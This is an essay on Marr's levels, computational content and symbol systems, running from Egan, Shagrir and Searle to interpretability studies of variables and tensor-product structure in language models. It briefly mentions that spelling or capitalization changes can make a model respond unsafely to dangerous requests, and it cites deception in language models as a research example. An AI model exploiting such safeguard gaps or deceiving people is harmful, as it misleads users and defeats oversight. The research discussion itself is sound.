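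If σ is one unit and brightness jumps by 100 across a straight line, the filter's output is about +24 at one unit to the dark side, 0 on the line and about −24 at one unit to the light side. The point where the output changes sign is a zero-crossing, and theorists say the system has detected an edge there. But a sharp shadow or a change of paint could produce exactly the same numbers as the boundary of an object.

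Egan (1992), in *Individualism, Computation, and Perceptual Content*, points out that Marr called some early symbols "edges" and "bars" but warned that individual symbols did not reliably match object boundaries. Sharp changes that appear in the same place when the system filters the image at several widths are better evidence of something physical.

### Burge, Segal and Egan

Tyler Burge argued in 1986 that the content of visual states in Marr's theory depends on the viewer's environment. He was attacking individualism, the view that the nature of a person's mental states does not depend on the person's physical or social surroundings. Marr's theory explains how vision arrives at accurate representations, and Burge took it to identify those representations by the objects and properties that normally cause them. In a world with different objects and optical laws, the same visual system could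 have represented different things without any change inside the viewer.

Gabriel Segal denied that the theory has this consequence. The early "edge" symbols do reliably correlate with features of the image. Segal concluded that the symbols' content is narrow, meaning that physically identical viewers share it even if they live in different worlds.

Frances Egan rejects an assumption behind both positions, that a computational state with different content would be a different state. Marr described ∇²G ∗ I as "a precise specification of what the retina does", and nothing in the formula refers to edges. A filter of the same kind could smooth a signal in the auditory system, where it would compute the same function. Egan argues in *How to Think about Mental Content* that the mathematical function belongs to the theory proper, while talk of edges is an "intentional gloss" that connects the mathematics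 to what people wanted explained, which is how they see.

Egan illustrates this with two physically identical visual mechanisms on different planets. On Earth, the mechanism's states correlate with object boundaries. On Twin Earth, where light behaves differently, they correlate with shadows, and tracking shadows helps creatures there see what is around them. A textbook for both planets could say that the mechanism represents "edgedows", a property that covers both edges and shadows. This would be accurate, but readers on Earth would need an appendix explaining how they see edges. Egan concludes that the choice between "edge" and "edgedow" depends on what readers want explained, since the mechanism is the same either way.

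Egan has a good case that the filter's identity does not depend on edges. But on Egan's account, the theory proper also includes general facts about the environment, such as that coinciding intensity changes usually correspond to a boundary or a change in surface or lighting. These facts are needed to explain why computing ∇²G ∗ I helps anyone to see. So the environment is part of the explanation, as Burge thought, even if it does not determine what kind of state the filter is in.

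### Shagrir's circuit

Egan's argument works only if the mechanism's physical makeup determines which function it computes. In *Content, Computation and Externalism*, Shagrir describes a circuit whose physical makeup does not determine this. The circuit has two gates that receive the same two input voltages. The table gives sample voltages that fit his description.

| Inputs (volts) | Outputs (volts) | Above 5 counts as 1 | Above 2.5 counts as 1 |
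|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 0 + 0 = 00 | 0, 0 → 0, 0 |
| 1 and 8 | 3 and 8 | 0 + 1 = 01 | 0, 1 → 1, 1 |
| 3 and 3 | 3 and 3 | 0 + 0 = 00 | 1, 1 → 1, 1 |
| 8 and 8 | 8 and 3 | 1 + 1 = 10 | 1, 1 → 1, 1 |

The circuit adds two binary digits if the cutoff is 5 volts. If the cutoff is 2.5 volts, both of its gates compute OR, so it does not add. In the first section's AND/OR unit, only the meaning of 0 and 1 was open to interpretation, but in this circuit we can also choose which voltages count as 0 and which as 1.

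Both descriptions are true of the circuit, but someone who studies it as an adder uses only one of them. Shagrir argues that the content of the circuit's states determines which one. If a neuron's activity is below a certain level for green objects and above it for red ones, the cutoff belongs at that level. The colours themselves don't matter, since round and rectangular objects would give the same cutoff if they fell into the same two groups. Shagrir therefore agrees with Egan that a module computing the same function for an eye and an ear is doing the same computation. But he adds that one physical module might compute AND in an eye and OR in an ear, because the things it responds to are grouped differently.

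The argument's weak point is the claim that only content could select which computation the circuit performs. If the circuit's output goes to a lamp that lights above 5 volts, we have a reason to put the cutoff at 5 without saying what the voltages stand for. Shagrir replies that the same argument can be applied to the circuit and lamp together. But this works only if the larger system is also ambiguous, and it may not be. His example shows that content can settle what a mechanism computes, but it doesn't show that only content can.

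### Newell, Dennett and McCarthy

According to Newell, an observer is justified in saying that an agent knows something if the agent's behaviour follows from that knowledge and the principle of rationality. This is close to Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, in which an observer treats a system as having beliefs and desires and expects it to act on them rationally. Dennett contrasted the intentional stance with a subpersonal stance, which Newell matched with the symbol level.

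In 1874 Franz Brentano used aboutness to separate the mental from the physical. On his view, nobody could describe the same system as both. Dennett dropped this separation, a step Newell especially approved of. But Newell complained that Dennett gave no technical analysis of the systems in question, did not work out how the higher description reduces to the lower one, and made the levels depend on the observer. Newell believed that the levels exist whether or not anyone adopts a stance.

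It is hard to see what this realism adds to the predictions, since Newell himself defined knowledge as whatever an observer can ascribe. Kirsh (1983) defended the realist side in *Representation and Rationality*, proposing "robustness" as the test of whether a state is real and arguing that knowledge states could be as robust as any in science. He also denied that realism about knowledge requires the brain to store each thing a person knows as a sentence in an inner language. This is compatible with Newell's knowledge level, which leaves open how a system encodes what it knows. But someone on Dennett's side could accept that the ascriptions are reliable and still say that reliability is all there is to having knowledge.

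Newell also cited John McCarthy's 1979 essay on ascribing mental qualities to machines. McCarthy was willing to ascribe beliefs even to a thermostat. Newell found many of his own points in the essay, though McCarthy had not proposed a new level of computer system.

An earlier example of McCarthy's shows that an observer may have to make fine distinctions when ascribing knowledge. Mary has the same telephone number as Mike. Pat knows Mike's number and dials it. A program that has these facts should conclude that Pat dialled Mary's number, but not that Pat knows Mary's number. Newell thought the difficulty disappears if the program models Pat as an agent whose knowledge is stored in specific data structures. This separates the two conclusions, but it relies on data structures, which the knowledge level was supposed to leave out.

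Newell admitted that the knowledge level assumes that knowledge is about something and does not explain how. He expected the explanation to come partly from the symbol level, where symbols designate things outside the system, and partly from the mechanisms below it. But by his definition, a zero-crossing designates the image, the light and, usually, the boundary of an object, because it enables a visual system to behave in ways that depend on each of them. The definition therefore does not determine which of them the zero-crossing represents.

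### What ties a code to one interpretation?

Pylyshyn held that explanations of behaviour have to mention what a system's codes represent, because physical descriptions miss some generalizations. He also held that the codes cause behaviour through their physical form. This gives a reason to interpret the codes, but no reason to prefer one interpretation over another.

Egan says a computational description needs two mappings. A realization function, fR, sorts a system's physical states into symbols, as the 5-volt cutoff sorts voltages into 0s and 1s. An interpretation function, fI, assigns contents to the symbols. The rules for handling symbols constrain fI very little, as Pylyshyn's example of the inference about John's marriage shows. Every step would be just as valid if P meant that the soup is hot and Q meant that it is cold. Egan says one could map the states of a visual system onto sounds,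 or onto the batting averages of the New York Mets.

Many philosophers have tried to rule out the unwanted mappings by finding a natural relation, such as what normally causes a symbol or what it evolved to respond to. A frog flicks out its tongue at small dark moving things, most of which are flies. The visual state that triggers the flick might represent a fly, food or a small dark moving thing. All of these fit the causal history, and Egan argues that no natural relation will single one out. Terence Horgan and George Graham suggested that conscious experience could fix the contents of some states and, through them, the contents of the rest. Egan replies that scientists don't work this way. Charles Gallistel, for example, studied how the Tunisian desert ant forages and where it goes wrong, and concluded that it represents its own position without considering what an ant might experience.

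Pylyshyn's example of the roadside witness provides a better kind of evidence than the example of the frog. Someone who sees the crash but knows that a television crew is rehearsing will not phone for help. The state that leads to the call must therefore represent an accident, not just something that looks like one. This kind of evidence exists only where behaviour changes sensibly with the system's other beliefs. Pylyshyn himself holds that early vision does not change in this way, so his reasons for ascribing content are weakest for the states that Marr's interpreters argue about, and the same problem arises for trained networks.

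### Searle's wall

The philosopher John Searle attacked fR, the mapping that seems safer, in his 1990 presidential address to the American Philosophical Association, *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* He argued that physics alone doesn't make anything a 0 or a 1, and that somebody has to treat it as one. He said that, by the standard definition of computation, the wall behind him was running the word processor Wordstar, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules matched the program's structure. He added that a big enough wall would be running every program, including any that the brain runs.

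A wall can do addition on these terms. The stroke-adding machine takes eight steps to add 2 and 3. Someone could record the state of the wall's molecules at eight successive moments and label those states, in order, as the machine's eight steps. Under those labels, the wall has carried out the calculation.

David Chalmers replied in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996) that a system must pass through the right sequence and must also be one that would have behaved correctly with other inputs. If the tape had held 2 and 4, the machine would have taken nine steps and left six strokes. The eight labels do not determine what the wall would have done, or even which state of the wall would count as "2 and 4". Chalmers also required separate parts of the program's state to correspond to separate parts of the physical system, because a device as simple as a clock with a dial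 can meet the first requirement for programs whose states have no parts.

Newell's levels already met much of this demand, because a logic gate must output the right bit for every voltage in its working range.

Searle had conceded that a stricter definition that mentioned causal relations between the program's states could probably exclude the wall, but he thought his main objection would survive. People might find objects in nature shaped like chairs, but these would be chairs only for someone who used them as chairs. Similarly, Searle accepted that scientists could find a pattern in the brain that matches a program, but denied that the pattern would make the brain a computer or explain anything beyond what the physiology explains.

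This concession narrows the dispute to the word "computes". If the pattern covers inputs that never occur, then whether the circuit would add any two digits doesn't depend on the observer. But things that don't compute also meet this counterfactual condition. Within some range, a harder hammer blow always drives a nail farther into the wood, and Searle was right that this doesn't make the nail a computer that works out how far to go.

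Unlike the nail, the visual system has intermediate results that later processes use. Searle asked who inside the head reads the three-dimensional description that Marr's theory produces. The processes that recognize objects and guide the hand can use it, so no little person is needed to read it. Egan makes such use a condition for having content. Shagrir points out that a module in the visual system extracts depth whatever observers choose to study. This answers Searle's question but doesn't explain why seeing is a conscious experience, which he also thought a computational account left out.

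Chalmers's reply also doesn't settle which computation a system performs. Shagrir notes that the reply doesn't affect his circuit example, because he claims only that some systems realize more than one structure. The circuit would follow both the adding table and the OR table for every input in its range, so under either reading it passes the test that the wall fails.

### What each framework borrows

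Marr's approach justifies attributing a content by showing how a computation succeeds at a task, and it also gives a clear account of error. In an Ames room, the filter computes the same function as always, but the viewer gets the shape of the room wrong. This is a mistake only relative to the task of seeing what is where. Marr takes that task as given. Egan observes that theorists of vision assume from the outset that people succeed in seeing their surroundings, so their statement of the problem already mentions what vision is about. Marr's justification therefore could not be applied to a device whose purpose is unknown.

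In Newell's approach, an observer can justifiably ascribe knowledge to an agent without knowing its machinery, as long as the ascriptions keep predicting what the agent does. The approach relies on the symbol level for its notion of designation. It also presupposes an observer who is an agent, because in Newell's theory only an agent can ascribe knowledge. That observer's knowledge is also about the world, so the theory can't explain how anything came to be about the world.

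For Pylyshyn, mentioning content is justified when a generalization has to cover systems with different codes. His approach takes the interpretation of each code as given. The evidence for that interpretation has to come from all three of causes, behaviour and the theorist's purposes.

Egan does not regard such borrowing as a failure, because a theory meant to explain meaning would make no progress by positing internal states that already have meaning. But Egan's approach also assumes that the filter's inputs and outputs stand for numbers when it describes the filter as computing ∇²G ∗ I, and no causal or evolutionary account explains how a physical state comes to stand for a number.

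## Does a neural network have a symbol level?

Anyone who interprets a machine's states first has to decide which states to interpret. In a programmed computer, the obvious candidates are the expressions in its memory. A neural network has only activations and weights. Research that modelled the mind with neural networks was called connectionism, and Pylyshyn (1984), in *Why "Computing" Requires Symbols*, argued that activations and weights could never explain behaviour that depends on knowledge and inference: "No connectionist device, however complex, will do."

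### Why addition needs states with parts

Pylyshyn's example was addition. One could describe any computer with a table that lists each of its total states and the state that follows. But Pylyshyn held that no finite table of this kind can state the general rule for adding, because the rule is about how to turn one expression made of numerals into another.

An addition table for every pair of numbers from 0 to 999 has a million rows and doesn't cover 1,000 + 1. The school rule for adding one column needs only 200 rows, one for each combination of two digits and a carry of 0 or 1, and it works for numbers of any length. However, a machine can follow the column rule only if its states contain separate digits. Each part that the rule mentions must also have its own physical property that helps cause the next state, as with Pylyshyn's codes for beliefs.

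Pylyshyn contrasted neural networks with a Turing machine, which keeps a finite control box separate from a tape of symbols, so that one finite set of rules can handle infinitely many tapes. He thought networks lacked this separation. He did not object to parallel processing, since he expected the mind to be massively parallel and perhaps barely recognizable as a computer.

The argument shows that the states need parts, but it shows less clearly that those parts must be symbols. A single unit that has two weights of 1 and outputs its total input can add any two activations, within the limits of its precision. Its state has one part for each number but contains no numerals. Pylyshyn also ruled out analog computers, which work with continuous quantities like these activations, but he left that argument for another occasion. His conclusion about networks assumes that their states lack parts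 of the right kind, which researchers can check only by looking inside the networks.

### Systematicity

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that networks lack representations built from parts. They imagined two machines that infer A from "A and B". The first is a network in which a node labelled "A and B" excites another node labelled "A". The second, which they called Classical, writes down P whenever an expression of the form "P and Q" appears on its tape. The Classical machine's expression "A and B" contains "A" as a part, and the machine responds to that structure. In the network, only the label has parts, and relabelling the nodes at random would not change how the network runs.

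They used this difference to explain what they called systematicity. People who can understand "dogs chase cats" can also understand "cats chase dogs". A Classical system builds both thoughts from the same parts, so a system that can build one can also build the other. If a network has a separate node for each thought, its designer could include one node and leave out the other. Even if the network had both, its architecture would not explain why people who have one ability always have the other.

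This led to a dilemma for connectionists. If a network's representations have no meaningful parts, the network does not explain systematicity. If they do have such parts and the network's processes respond to them, the network implements a Classical system, which Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted was possible. They added that spreading a representation over many units would not give it the right structure, because the activity of each unit might mean nothing by itself.

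On Pylyshyn's view, a network is still relevant to psychology even if it is an implementation. He held that a mind's algorithms depend on its functional architecture, so a psychologist who wants to know why people are slow at some inferences and quick at others would need to study the network.

### Which level does a network describe?

The dilemma's second half recalls Broadbent's view that networks describe only implementation. According to Rumelhart and McClelland (1985), in *Levels Indeed! A Response to Broadbent*, he accepted their claim that memory is distributed over many connections but placed psychology at Marr's computational level. They defended the algorithmic level by pointing out that a computational theory doesn't cover how long a task takes, which problems are hard or how performance degrades, all of which psychologists study. One rival theory they had in mind was John Morton's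 model of word recognition, in which each word has its own detector, or logogen.

Some of Rumelhart and McClelland's colleagues compared a psychological theory to a Pascal program, and a network to the assembly code (low-level machine instructions) compiled from it. Rumelhart and McClelland pointed out that the two match exactly only because the compiler made one from the other. A programmer working directly in assembly code can write code with no exact Pascal equivalent. This is their best argument, and it also applies to later networks. Training does not start from a symbolic program, so there may be no exact program for researchers to recover.

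They preferred a comparison with physics, in which Newton's mechanics approximates quantum theory and breaks down in known conditions. A theorist who uses logogens, or word detectors, has to decide whether a word has one or three. In a network, a logogen is only an approximate description of a pattern among many units, so a word could have the equivalent of half a logogen.

Paul Smolensky had suggested that comparison to them, and *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (Smolensky, 1988) developed it into a proposal for a level between symbols and neurons. At this level, one symbol of a symbolic theory is a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit's activity stands for some finer feature. Smolensky called these activities subsymbols. A single symbolic step, such as fetching an item from memory, may take many small numerical operations. The connections act as soft constraints,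 which push the network towards a result without guaranteeing it, and a hard rule describes the outcome only approximately.

Fodor and Pylyshyn objected that subsymbols are still representations, only of finer features. They were right that finer features do not explain how representations combine, and Smolensky thought it "far from clear" that networks were powerful enough for high-level cognition. But the two views lead to different predictions about a network that follows rules well. The symbolic description should hold exactly if the network implements a symbol system, but only approximately if Smolensky is right, with exceptions that depend on the network's underlying numerical values.

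### Variables in a language model

Language models make it possible to test this. Most are transformers, which divide text into tokens (words or pieces of words). Each of a transformer's many layers computes a vector, or list of numbers, for every token. Components called attention heads carry information from one token's position to another's.

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave Llama3-70B two examples of a pattern and an incomplete third. After "lamp tree lamp" and "rock shoe rock", for instance, "fish door" should continue with "fish". The pattern was either ABA, as in this example, or ABB. The researchers chose the tokens at random, so familiar associations between words were no help, but the model still got 95% of the problems right.

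They found three groups of attention heads that each appear to perform one step of the task. In early layers, "symbol abstraction heads" compare the tokens within an example and mark the last one as an A or a B. In the middle layers, "symbolic induction heads" use these marks to predict whether an A or a B comes next. In later layers, "retrieval heads" look up which token is the A or B of the unfinished example.

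To find the heads, the researchers copied activations between prompts in which the same word had different roles. "Lamp" is an A in "lamp tree lamp" but a B in "tree lamp lamp". If a head's output carries the role, copying it from the second prompt into the first should push the model towards the answer for the other pattern. This happened for a fairly small set of heads. As the researchers disabled more of these heads, the probability of the correct answer quickly fell to zero. Disabling other heads in the same layers had this effect only once nearly all the heads were disabled.

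A state that stands for A regardless of which word fills the role is a good candidate for a variable, and using that state to fetch the word is close to what Newell meant by designation. But the outputs of the first two groups also carried some information about the particular words, so the variables were not fully abstract. The variables also stand only for places in a pattern, while Pylyshyn's examples concerned beliefs about fires and accidents. This experiment does not test whether a model has states with that sort of content.

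In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained much smaller transformers on a similar task. These models developed symbol abstraction heads but neither of the other two kinds. They applied the rule by gradually rotating the vector at the last position until the right token was in the part that determines the output. The small models and Llama therefore seem to use different algorithms, although the descriptions of both include A and B. Even a simple network with no attention heads developed interchangeable states for A and B, so such states do not require a transformer.

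### Words and their roles

Representing a sentence takes more than two variables. If a network represented "dogs chase cats" by adding up a vector for each word, "cats chase dogs" would have the same total. In 1990, Smolensky proposed solving this with the tensor product, which multiplies every number in a word's vector by every number in a vector for its role.

Suppose "dogs" is (1, 0), "cats" is (0, 1), the subject role is (1, 1) and the object role is (1, −1). Leaving out the verb, the two sentences become

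dogs chase cats: (1, 1, 0, 0) + (0, 0, 1, −1) = (1, 1, 1, −1)

cats chase dogs: (1, −1, 0, 0) + (0, 0, 1, 1) = (1, −1, 1, 1)

The totals now differ, and we can recover the subject by multiplying each word's pair of numbers by the subject vector (1, 1), adding the two products and halving the sum. In the first sentence, this gives 1 for "dogs", the subject, and 0 for "cats".

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested whether ordinary networks arrive at this arrangement through training. Smolensky was one of the researchers. They fitted an equation of the form

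E = W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b

to a network's activations. Each f is the vector for a word or number, each r is the vector for its role, ⊗ is the tensor product, and W and b stretch, rotate and shift the result. Then they replaced the network's own activations with the equation's output. In GPT-OSS-20b, a model from OpenAI, they did this in every layer, for everything in the input that varied between problems. Across six tasks in arithmetic, logic, code and English grammar, average accuracy stayed within about 2.4 percentage points of the model's own.

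Any vector can be written as a sum of others in endlessly many ways, so finding one such sum does little to show that these are real parts. The researchers' editing experiments are good evidence that they are. In "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they subtracted the vector for "polite" as a description of the object and added the one for "polite" as a description of the subject. GPT-OSS then generally responded as if the economists were polite. Across 31 types of edit, the model gave the intended answer about 90% of the time. There would be no reason to expect this if the way of dividing up the vector were arbitrary.

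They also fitted the equation with some combinations left out, such as a certain noun as subject, then tested it on those combinations. The equation should fail on them if the network stores each combination as a separate item. For GPT-OSS, it did clearly better than chance on five of the six tasks. The exception was arithmetic, the subject of Pylyshyn's example.

These results have two limits. A good fit does not show that the network uses exactly the roles the researchers chose to test. The researchers also needed models with public weights that could run on a single graphics processor, so the results do not directly cover the strongest current systems.

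### Failures of systematic generalization

The best evidence against a symbol level comes from networks that learn a task and then fail on new combinations. In 2020, Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen trained networks to translate English sentences into representations of their meaning. As McCoy and colleagues recount, a network trained on "hedgehog" only as a subject often made mistakes when the word appeared as an object. This is the sort of gap that Fodor and Pylyshyn said people do not have.

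Li and Webb produced a similar failure on purpose. During training, half of the words appeared only as A and the other half only as B. Models with a vocabulary of 100 words learned the task but failed when the test reversed these roles, while models with larger vocabularies passed.

Solving new problems did not guarantee that a model had variables either. Models trained on 100 words with no such bias solved problems they had not seen, but swapping their internal states for A and B changed the answer to the other rule's answer only 5% of the time. With 500 or more words, the swap did so close to 100% of the time. For models trained on 100 words, training on ten rules instead of two raised the rate to 95%, and very long training eventually raised it sharply too.

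Large language models have far more varied training, and their failures are less stark. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, note that a change in capitalization or spelling can still make a model respond unsafely to a dangerous request. They add that people, like models, judge the validity of an argument less well when their knowledge of the world interferes.

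McCoy and colleagues suggest that a network may develop structured representations only for the combinations it has encountered. This would reconcile their results with the hedgehog failures, but it would weaken the link between structure and systematicity. Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted the parts of a thought to explain why someone can think new thoughts with the same parts. Structure that covers only familiar combinations would not explain this.

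### Was Pylyshyn wrong?

Pylyshyn's sentence is false as a statement about devices. Llama3-70B and GPT-OSS are networks of weighted connections, and they can apply a rule to words chosen at random. Fodor and Pylyshyn's claim that networks cannot have an expandable memory is also false for transformers. A transformer applies the same weights at every position, so a longer prompt gives it more activations to work with, up to some limit, without changing its connections.

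Pylyshyn's argument has held up better than his conclusion. He said that a system that follows a general rule must have states with parts that match the rule, and that these parts must cause its behaviour. Yang and colleagues and McCoy and colleagues found parts of roughly this kind in networks that nobody had designed to have them. Griffiths and colleagues instead place symbolic systems mainly at Marr's computational level, as descriptions of the problems that minds and networks learn to solve. They argue that a network's success undermines the old behavioural evidence for symbols at the algorithmic level. They are right about the behavioural evidence, but the experiments inside the models suggest that some symbolic structure belongs at the algorithmic level too.

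In their argument from systematicity, Fodor and Pylyshyn were right that a network's architecture does not guarantee that it will be systematic, since Li and Webb's transformers were systematic or not depending on their training data. But a mind with systematic thoughts could still be a network, because it might have learned to be systematic.

Whether these models implement symbol systems depends on how exact an implementation has to be. McCoy and colleagues trained a separate network to reconstruct sentences from a model's activations at the full stop. The network reconstructed 71% of complex sentences exactly from activations in the middle layer of GPT-OSS, and 96% from the equation's tidier version of those activations. They conclude that the symbolic structure is present but imperfect, as Smolensky expected in 1988. The parts of the activations that interfere with reconstruction may still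 be useful to GPT-OSS for other purposes.

Newell also thought that every level of a computer was an approximation, but he was thinking of faults that engineers can repair. When one of the edits to GPT-OSS fails to produce the intended answer, there may be no faulty part to repair, and the explanation has to come from the activations and weights.

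## How do interpretability researchers apply Marr's levels?

Marr could largely take for granted the purpose of the system he studied, but he had to infer its algorithm, and physiologists could record only a few of its cells at a time. The designers of a neural network choose its training objective, the score that training is meant to improve, and can read every weight, but training produces the algorithm. Keller and Eisenmann (2026) point out in *Understanding Large Language Models* that people understand the chips, the matrix multiplications and the objective, but still fail to predict much of what a language model can do.

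An analyst can fill in all three of Marr's levels without learning much about a network. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (Davies and Khakzar, 2024) observes that someone could name the network's vectors as its representations and its whole calculation as its algorithm. This would be true, but it would leave out what the vectors stand for and which steps transform them.

### From training procedures to trained networks

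Hamrick and Mohamed (2020), in *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning*, applied Marr's levels to DQN, a system that learned to play Atari games. At the computational level, its goal was to choose actions that earn reward. At the algorithmic level, it used Q-learning, which improves estimates of the future reward each action will bring. The implementational level covered the network's architecture and software. They used the levels to clarify the complaint that DQN did not really know what a ball or a paddle was. This could be an objection to the goal, which is defined only in terms of reward, or to the network, whose representations may be poorly suited to representing distinct objects.

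Davies and Khakzar object that this analysis describes the learning process. Q-learning adjusts the weights, and the trained network uses some other procedure to pick a move.

Three proposals in 2024 applied the levels to the finished network. Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, went back to the four levels of Marr and Poggio's 1976 memo and used them to explain how a language model recalls facts:

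- Computational: given a subject and a relation, such as "France" and "capital", return the attribute that completes the fact.
- Algorithmic: raise the scores of words linked to the subject, to the relation and to the two together, add up the scores, and choose the highest.
- Primitive operations: use a memory made of paired vectors, in which a "key" matches a pattern in the input and a "value" supplies the associated information.
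- Implementational: store the pairs in attention layers or in MLP layers, which process each token's vector separately.

If "France" adds 2 to the scores of Paris and Lyon, and "capital" adds 2 to those of Paris and Rome, Paris has the highest score, 4. Vilas and colleagues complained that in many studies, researchers stop once they have found the parts that affect a behaviour. For example, researchers had located factual information in the middle MLP layers of a GPT model, but later work showed that changing those layers would not necessarily edit the facts as expected.

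In *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024), He, Achterberg and colleagues urged researchers to start at Marr's top level. Someone studying deception in a language model should first decide what counts as lying for such a system, then ask how the model represents the truth and the intention to deceive, and only then look for the units involved. They thought most research had started with the units. Davies and Khakzar divided Marr's middle level in two. They used "semantic interpretation" for the study of what a network represents, and "algorithmic interpretation" for the study of what operations it performs on those representations.

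### Ku and colleagues' version

Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, matched each level with methods from the study of minds. Their computational level covers the training objective and also the ideal solution to a problem, which they compare with what the model does. For example, the probability of an event and the probability that it will not happen should satisfy

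P(A) + P(not A) = 1

When researchers asked GPT-4 for such probabilities in separate questions, the totals were systematically wrong. Ku and colleagues treat departures from the ideal as clues to the algorithm. Their approach is closer to Bayesian modelling than to Marr's own.

At the algorithmic level, interpretability researchers use methods that psychologists developed to study people without looking inside their brains. These methods also work on models whose weights are private. Models that process both images and text are good at spotting an object that differs from everything around it. If the target is a combination of features, such as a red square among red circles and blue squares, they do worse as the number of objects increases. They also sometimes report one object's colour with another's shape. Ku and colleagues infer that the models process several objects at once, using shared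 representations of colour and shape that interfere with one another. The inference is reasonable, but error patterns can only narrow down the possible algorithms.

At the implementational level, Ku and colleagues put artificial neurons, circuits and sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to rewrite a model's activation vector x as a sum of directions from a long list:

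x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

The list has more directions d than x has numbers, but training keeps most of the amounts f at zero for any one input. Researchers look at the inputs that make a particular f large and work out what its direction, or feature, might stand for. Davies and Khakzar describe a feature in one large model that was strongly active for text about the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages and for pictures of it. When researchers strengthened this feature, the model mentioned the bridge in answers where it normally would not.

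### Where do circuits belong?

| | Computational level | Sparse autoencoder features | Circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vilas and colleagues | A capacity, such as factual recall, and why the setting calls for it | Implementational | Implementational, though some studies also give an algorithm |
| He and colleagues | What the system does and the goals that shape it | Algorithmic | Implementational |
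| Davies and Khakzar | The desired mapping from inputs to outputs | Algorithmic, as representations | Algorithmic, as operations |
| Ku and colleagues | The training objective and ideal solutions | Implementational | Implementational |

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "circuit". Given "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs", a language model can continue with "ley" by using what researchers call an induction circuit. This circuit can be described at the implementational level, as particular attention heads and the connections between them, or at the algorithmic level, as a procedure that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts whatever followed it. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) separates two steps: finding the smallest part of a network responsible for a behaviour, then explaining what algorithm that part carries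 out. Other writers use "circuit" for both, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) introduces circuits as a high-level abstraction of how features interact.

*From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a paper on assessing AI consciousness, offers a way to sort such descriptions. It treats each of Marr's levels as a set of possible states, with maps that send many lower states to one higher state:

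g: implementation → algorithm

h: algorithm → computation

One possible test is to imagine a second trained network in which different heads do the same job. A description that is still true of the second network is algorithmic, while one that mentions the first network's heads by number is implementational. As with Newell's logic gates, the states must also follow one another in the right way, because grouping states together does not guarantee that there is an algorithm.

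Ku and colleagues seem to assign levels by method of study, which the test does not support. They put behavioural experiments at the algorithmic level and experiments on a model's internals at the implementational level. But Yang and colleagues' experiments on Llama3-70B's internals revealed how it marks words as A or B, which is part of an algorithm. Holtzman and Tan (2025) are more flexible in *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry*, associating prompting with the computational level and mechanistic interpretability with the implementational level, but expecting both to contribute to the algorithmic level. Ku and colleagues concede that neural networks blur the line between the algorithmic and implementational levels.

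Algorithm and implementation are also hard to separate because artificial neurons are numbers in a program rather than physical parts, and the same network can run on different chips. Keller and Eisenmann therefore treat the hardware as the substrate. McClamrock's point that one program can implement another applies here, since the attention heads implement the induction procedure and the chips implement the heads.

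The placement matters most for deciding when an explanation is finished. A researcher who thinks a wiring diagram is an algorithm may stop once they have the diagram. Vilas and colleagues hold that the researcher still has to say what operation each part performs and how the operations produce the answer.

### Weights, neurons or features?

Before analysing a network, researchers have to choose what to treat as its parts. McCoy and colleagues warn in their study of symbolic structure that the analysis is "doomed" if researchers choose the wrong ones.

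Different weights can produce the same outputs, so weights are a less safe choice than they seem, even though their values are known exactly. Suppose a unit turns negative sums into zero and passes positive ones on unchanged. If an engineer doubles its incoming weights and its constant, and halves its outgoing weights, the network's outputs stay the same. An individual weight therefore means little without the weights around it.

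Neurons became suspect because many respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. Three features can share two neurons if their directions are

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

The first neuron's activation changes for all three features. Later units can still tell which feature is present by taking the dot product of the activations with each feature's direction. If only A is present, this gives 1 for A and −0.5 for each of the others, and a unit that sets negative values to zero removes the errors. If two features are present together, the result for each falls to about 0.5. This works best when few features are active at once, which is why researchers look for sparse sums of directions.

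However, a vector can sometimes be written as more than one sparse sum. For example, (3, 2) equals both 3(1, 0) + 2(0, 1) and 1(1, 0) + 2(1, 1), and each sum uses two directions. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) concludes that sparse autoencoder features are underdetermined as mechanisms.

Neurons may be better units for describing a network than researchers had assumed. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons give as sparse a description as sparse autoencoders do, and they built a method for tracing circuits through these neurons. A sparse description needs only a few neurons for any one output, but each of those neurons may still respond to several unrelated things.

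Another advantage of neurons is that the network applies its fixed function f to each one separately, so the division into neurons is part of the network's calculation. A sparse autoencoder's directions, by contrast, come from training another network. Neurons are therefore a good choice for tracing how a particular output came about, but they aren't the right parts for every algorithm. For example, McCoy and colleagues edited units in GPT-OSS that each combined a word with its role and were spread over many neurons.

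### Does the objective predict anything?

If the computational level is useful, it should tell researchers something they could not easily get from the weights. The best-known attempt starts from next-token prediction, in which training adjusts a model to reduce

loss = −ln p(the token that actually came next)

The loss is 0.69 if the model gave the correct next token a probability of 50%, and 4.6 if the probability was 1%. *Embers of Autoregression* (R. Thomas McCoy and colleagues, 2023) argued that models trained to predict the next token should do better when the right answer is a likely piece of text, even in tasks where likelihood should not matter.

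Bayes' rule shows why. Suppose a list contains 29 letters and the model's processing of it favours 29 over 30 by three to one. If "30" is ten times as common as "29" in text, the combined odds are

(3/1) × (1/10) = 3/10

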